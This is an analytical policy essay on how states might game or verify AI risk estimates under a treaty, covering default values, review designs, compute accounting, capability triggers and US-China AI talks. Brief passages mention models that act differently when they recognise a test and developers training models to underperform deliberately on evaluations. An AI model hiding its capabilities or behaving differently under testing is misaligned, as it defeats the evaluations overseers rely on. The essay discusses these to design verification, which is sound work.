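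A default uplift can also be too low. If a government's own research suggests an uplift of 4, it can keep that finding private and use the default of 2.6, which understates its added risk by nearly half. Negotiators could make this harder by requiring states to register each study before it begins and to publish the result, so that withholding an unfavourable study would count as misreporting rather than gaming.

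### When silence counts as bad news

A default specifies how everyone should interpret missing evidence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sceptical readers can have a similar effect without a rule, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Their argument concerns sellers who can't lie about a product but may keep quiet about it.

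Suppose five states have risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can prove its own figure. If all of them stay silent, outsiders who know only the range will put each at the average, 3%. The states at 1% and 2% look worse than they are, so they show their evidence. The average for the silent states rises to 4%, which gives the state at 3% a reason to show its evidence. That raises the average to 4.5%, so the state at 4% does the same. Only the state at 5% is still silent, and everyone can infer from its silence that its risk is the highest.

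The argument works only if outsiders can check the evidence and disclosing it does the state little harm. Suppose disclosure hurts a state as much as a one-percentage-point rise in others' estimate of its risk, perhaps because the evidence reveals a military secret. The states at 1% and 2% still gain by disclosing. The state at 3% would lower its apparent risk from 4% to 3%, which only offsets the harm, so it may stay silent along with the two riskiest states. If it does, outsiders can't tell whether a state is silent because it has secrets to protect or because its systems are dangerous.

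States also find it easier to prove that they have something than that they don't. A government can show test results for one model, but it can't use them to prove that it hasn't trained a more dangerous one elsewhere. For AI, the argument is therefore strongest for individual values, such as how often safeguards fail, and weakest for the claim that a report is complete.

### Designs for reviewing AI estimates

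Each design below would remove a different way to lower an estimate. The designs differ greatly in how much a state would have to reveal.

| Design | What it would make harder | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run by reviewers | Choosing weak test settings, or submitting only the lowest of several scores | Use of the model without its safety filters, and control of the settings |
| Random choice of model version | Submitting results from an early or weak version | A full list of versions, and a way to confirm which one is under test |
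| Published sensitivity ranges | Combining convenient values without readers noticing | The calculation, but not the model |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Leaving out models that developers use only internally | Access like an employee's, during training and afterwards |
| Whistleblower channels | Hiding a system, or the reason for choosing a value | Safe contact between staff and reviewers |
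| Technical verification | Training or running large undeclared models | Monitoring hardware in data centres |

Reviewers who run the tests themselves may be worse than the developer at getting the best performance out of a model, and the developer has little reason to help them. This would be less of a problem if a rule barred states from reporting a score lower than any the developer has published, or shown to customers, for the same model and test. The developer's publicity would make it harder for its government to submit a low score. The rule would not help with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested testing such models as a subject for technical exchanges between the United States and China.

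A purely random choice of version would often miss the most dangerous one. If a developer has ten versions of a model and reviewers draw three, they have only a 30% chance of drawing the strongest. It would be better to test the newest version every time and draw others at random. The developer could still leave a version off the list reviewers draw from, or send a different version from the one they chose. A digital fingerprint, recorded when the developer first saves each version, would let reviewers detect a later substitution but not an omission.

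Sensitivity ranges show how an estimate changes when its uncertain values change. A state that reported 0.48% in the invented example would also have to publish the 8% that the cautious values give. It would have to vary the values together, because changing them one at a time from 0.48% would never give more than 1.9%. Readers would then see that the state had chosen the bottom of the range for every value. Publishing the range doesn't settle which figure counts towards the tolerable level, so the treaty would also need to specify a point in the range.

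Evaluators inside laboratories would learn much more. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving an outside evaluator employee-level access and continuing access to the systems that train a model. Such an evaluator could see internal models and test runs that the developer never submitted. But the proposal would make the evaluator independent of the company, not necessarily of the country. An American evaluator in an American laboratory might stop a developer from misleading the US government, but other governments would still have to trust what the US government told them. For a common method, the evaluator would also need the right to report to an international body.

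Whistleblowers are one of the few sources of evidence about motive, since an employee may know who asked for a lower uplift value and what the first calculation showed. But they would be hard to protect from their own government. Many states would treat a report to foreigners about a military model as espionage, and Greece prosecuted its chief statistician even over official deficit figures. A rival could also plant a false report, so reviewers should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, and they would need the right to do so.

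### Technical verification

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which AI agreements states could verify. Its judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

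| What states might agree to do | Could they verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

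The report focuses on computing hardware because chips are physical and so easier to control than data or algorithms. Under one scheme, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre, which both sides had checked, to run computations without exposing private information. A state could in principle send a model there, run an agreed test on it and release only the score.

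The most useful information for a risk estimate might be an account of how much computing capacity a state has and how much of it the state's declared AI work uses. Suppose a state's data centres can supply 100 units of computing a year and its declared AI work uses 60. The other 40 may have run ordinary business software, stood idle, or trained an undeclared model. The account wouldn't show which, but it would limit how much the state could have hidden and show reviewers where to ask questions. Satellite images and intelligence can help reviewers estimate the total. Harack and colleagues note that such methods reveal the broad shape of another state's investment in computing and power. These methods are of limited use for learning what the computers do.

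Even a perfect account would leave much of the risk formula unverified. Monitoring chips could confirm that a model exists and that a test ran as agreed, but not what share of attackers would succeed with the model's help. The account would also become less useful as algorithms improve, just as compute thresholds do.

### Secrecy and leaks to rivals

Governments will object first that review exposes their secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the openness needed to prove compliance is believed to make a state less secure, and they call it the central political challenge for some agreements. Releasing only a score from the data centre reduces the problem, but if the score measures how well a model plans cyberattacks, rivals still learn how capable the model is at them.

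President Trump made the leading state's version of this objection in September. He claimed that the US was at least a year ahead and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best Chinese models and their American rivals at only about 3% on benchmark scores in early October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The two claims use different measures, but if the gap is closing, the leading state has less to protect by refusing review and more to learn from taking part.

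Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials make a similar case for talking to Beijing, saying that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for an American audience, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to disclose less. States would accept a common method more readily if reviewers published every state's results on the same day and in the same form, so that no government revealed its figures first.

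A treaty could also vary reviewers' access according to how secret a system is. Reviewers might work directly with a commercial model, test a military one only inside the shared data centre, and assign a conservative default risk estimate to any system a state won't show them. A state could then keep a system secret, but it couldn't claim a low risk estimate for it. Other members would still have to know that the hidden system existed, which is why the account of computing capacity matters.

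### Capture, exit and outdated science

A reviewing body would need protection from the states it reviews, because it would depend on them for money and access, and many of its experts would come from their laboratories. A state could influence it without bribery, by getting a sympathetic expert appointed to the panel that sets the default uplift or by delaying the budget after a critical report. Fixed contributions and random assignment of reviewers would help protect the reports. The defaults need a separate safeguard, because every frontier state would benefit from a low default. States could agree in advance on a rule for setting the defaults instead of voting on each value. For example, the rule could be to take the upper end of the 95% interval from the best published trial. States would still argue over which trial was best, but they would be arguing about evidence.

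Strict rules may also drive states away. Kyoto's parties made concessions to keep countries in, and an AI treaty without the main developers would have few frontier systems to review. The deterrence condition gives some guidance on what to concede. Negotiators could give a state more time, or openly set it a higher tolerable level, and still keep the common values that make its risk estimate comparable with other states'. Letting it choose a convenient value for uplift would hide the concession in a number that looks scientific. Some governments would prefer that, because a visible exception would be harder to defend at home.

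Another objection is that a fixed value may turn out to be wrong. If a treaty sets uplift at 2.6 and a better trial then finds 1.3, every report will be wrong until the members change the value. Defaults can also become too low as models improve. To limit this, the treaty could let a trial support a value for, say, 12 months, after which the default would rise by a set amount unless someone had tested newer models. States could also publish an alternative estimate beside the official one, so that scientists could debate it without changing the state's obligations. When the official value did change, reviewers would have to recalculate every state's figures, including its baseline, on the same date.

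Expiry dates would make the system more expensive, and eight-week trials may not keep up with developers who release new models every few months. The default could then rise because testers were slow, even if the models hadn't become more dangerous.

### Capability triggers instead of risk totals

Many values in a risk estimate rest on judgement, so states could agree to act on what a model can do instead. They could set capability triggers, which are test results that create a duty. For example, if a model completes a simulated attack on a company network, the developer would have to strengthen its own security before using the model further.

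Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared the two approaches for companies in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They consider a limit on risk more principled, because it addresses the harm that people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, then rely mainly on the capability limits to make decisions.

States could apply this advice by running the invented formula backwards. With half of attackers getting past the safeguards and every system counted, the added risk reaches 1% at this uplift:

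20 × 0.005 × (uplift − 1) × 0.5 × 1 = 0.01, so uplift = 1.2.

Experts would then have to agree on which test result suggests an uplift of 1.2. This still requires judgement, but they would decide once for all states, before anyone knew which model would reach that result first. Under a risk total, each government makes such judgements about its own models every year.

A state could still game a trigger, most directly by testing badly. For example, a limit of 10 million tokens would have kept every model below a trigger based on "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated network attack. The number of attempts also matters. If a single success sets off the duty, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of setting it off in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. A trigger therefore has to specify the test settings and the number of attempts as well as the task.

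Developers could also train the model to do badly on the listed task but keep related abilities, or divide the work among several models that each stay below the trigger. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance, combinations of models, and distillation (using one model's outputs to help train another) among the open-ended challenges of evaluation. A developer could use distillation to pass some of a restricted model's abilities to a successor that had not yet taken the test.

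Negotiators would also have to choose which capabilities go on the list, and a state could try to keep its own strongest field off it. A trigger for cyberattacks would not cover a model that helps with biology. Triggers ignore how widely people use a model. A system that ten researchers run in a locked lab can trigger the same duty as one with a hundred million users, although the risk of misuse is very different.

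Even so, triggers would be harder to game than risk totals, at least until the science improves, because reviewers can repeat the tests behind them. A treaty could use risk totals only to decide where to set the triggers and to identify what they miss.

### What Washington and Beijing accept in late 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI but not to let each other check anything. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They even use different names for the dialogue in the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington calls it the Super Intelligence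 Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

The channel needs definitions before it can produce comparable reports. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing practices. This comes closest to a common method, since agreement on test settings would remove some of the choices a state could exploit. But the exchange wouldn't oblige either side to adopt the other's settings or publish its scores.

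When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that they had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported. The most specific result was the unwritten understanding on military decisions, which rules out autonomous AI for "major military actions" in Bessent's wording, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained which actions are major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Each side can therefore interpret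 the promise in its own favour, and the Oxford report rates military AI among the hardest subjects to verify.

The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Specialists had modest hopes for it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, and told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, also thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and there isn't enough of the data that such negotiations need. A common method could eventually supply some of that data, but states would have to start using it before a treaty required it.

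The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for describing risks without sharing their model parameters (the numbers inside a trained model), which might be acceptable sooner. Shared terms would make it harder for one state to call a break-in an incident while another calls it a test failure. But they would not stop a state from choosing a convenient uplift, and without access to the models, outsiders could check few of the reported scores.

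Some Chinese experts also favour rules that resemble triggers. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, opposed slowing AI in general but said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. These are individual experts' views, and such rules would still need tests that both governments accept.

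Evaluators' access differs between China and the United States. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch, as the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. These powers apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so they may not cover a model that it uses only internally. China's rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. Amodei's plan would give them that role in the United States, but it is a proposal and not federal regulation.

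Neither arrangement gives a foreign or international reviewer the right to enter a laboratory, run a test or see a list of models. Of the designs above, only published sensitivity ranges could work without those rights, because they require a government to reveal its calculation but not its systems.
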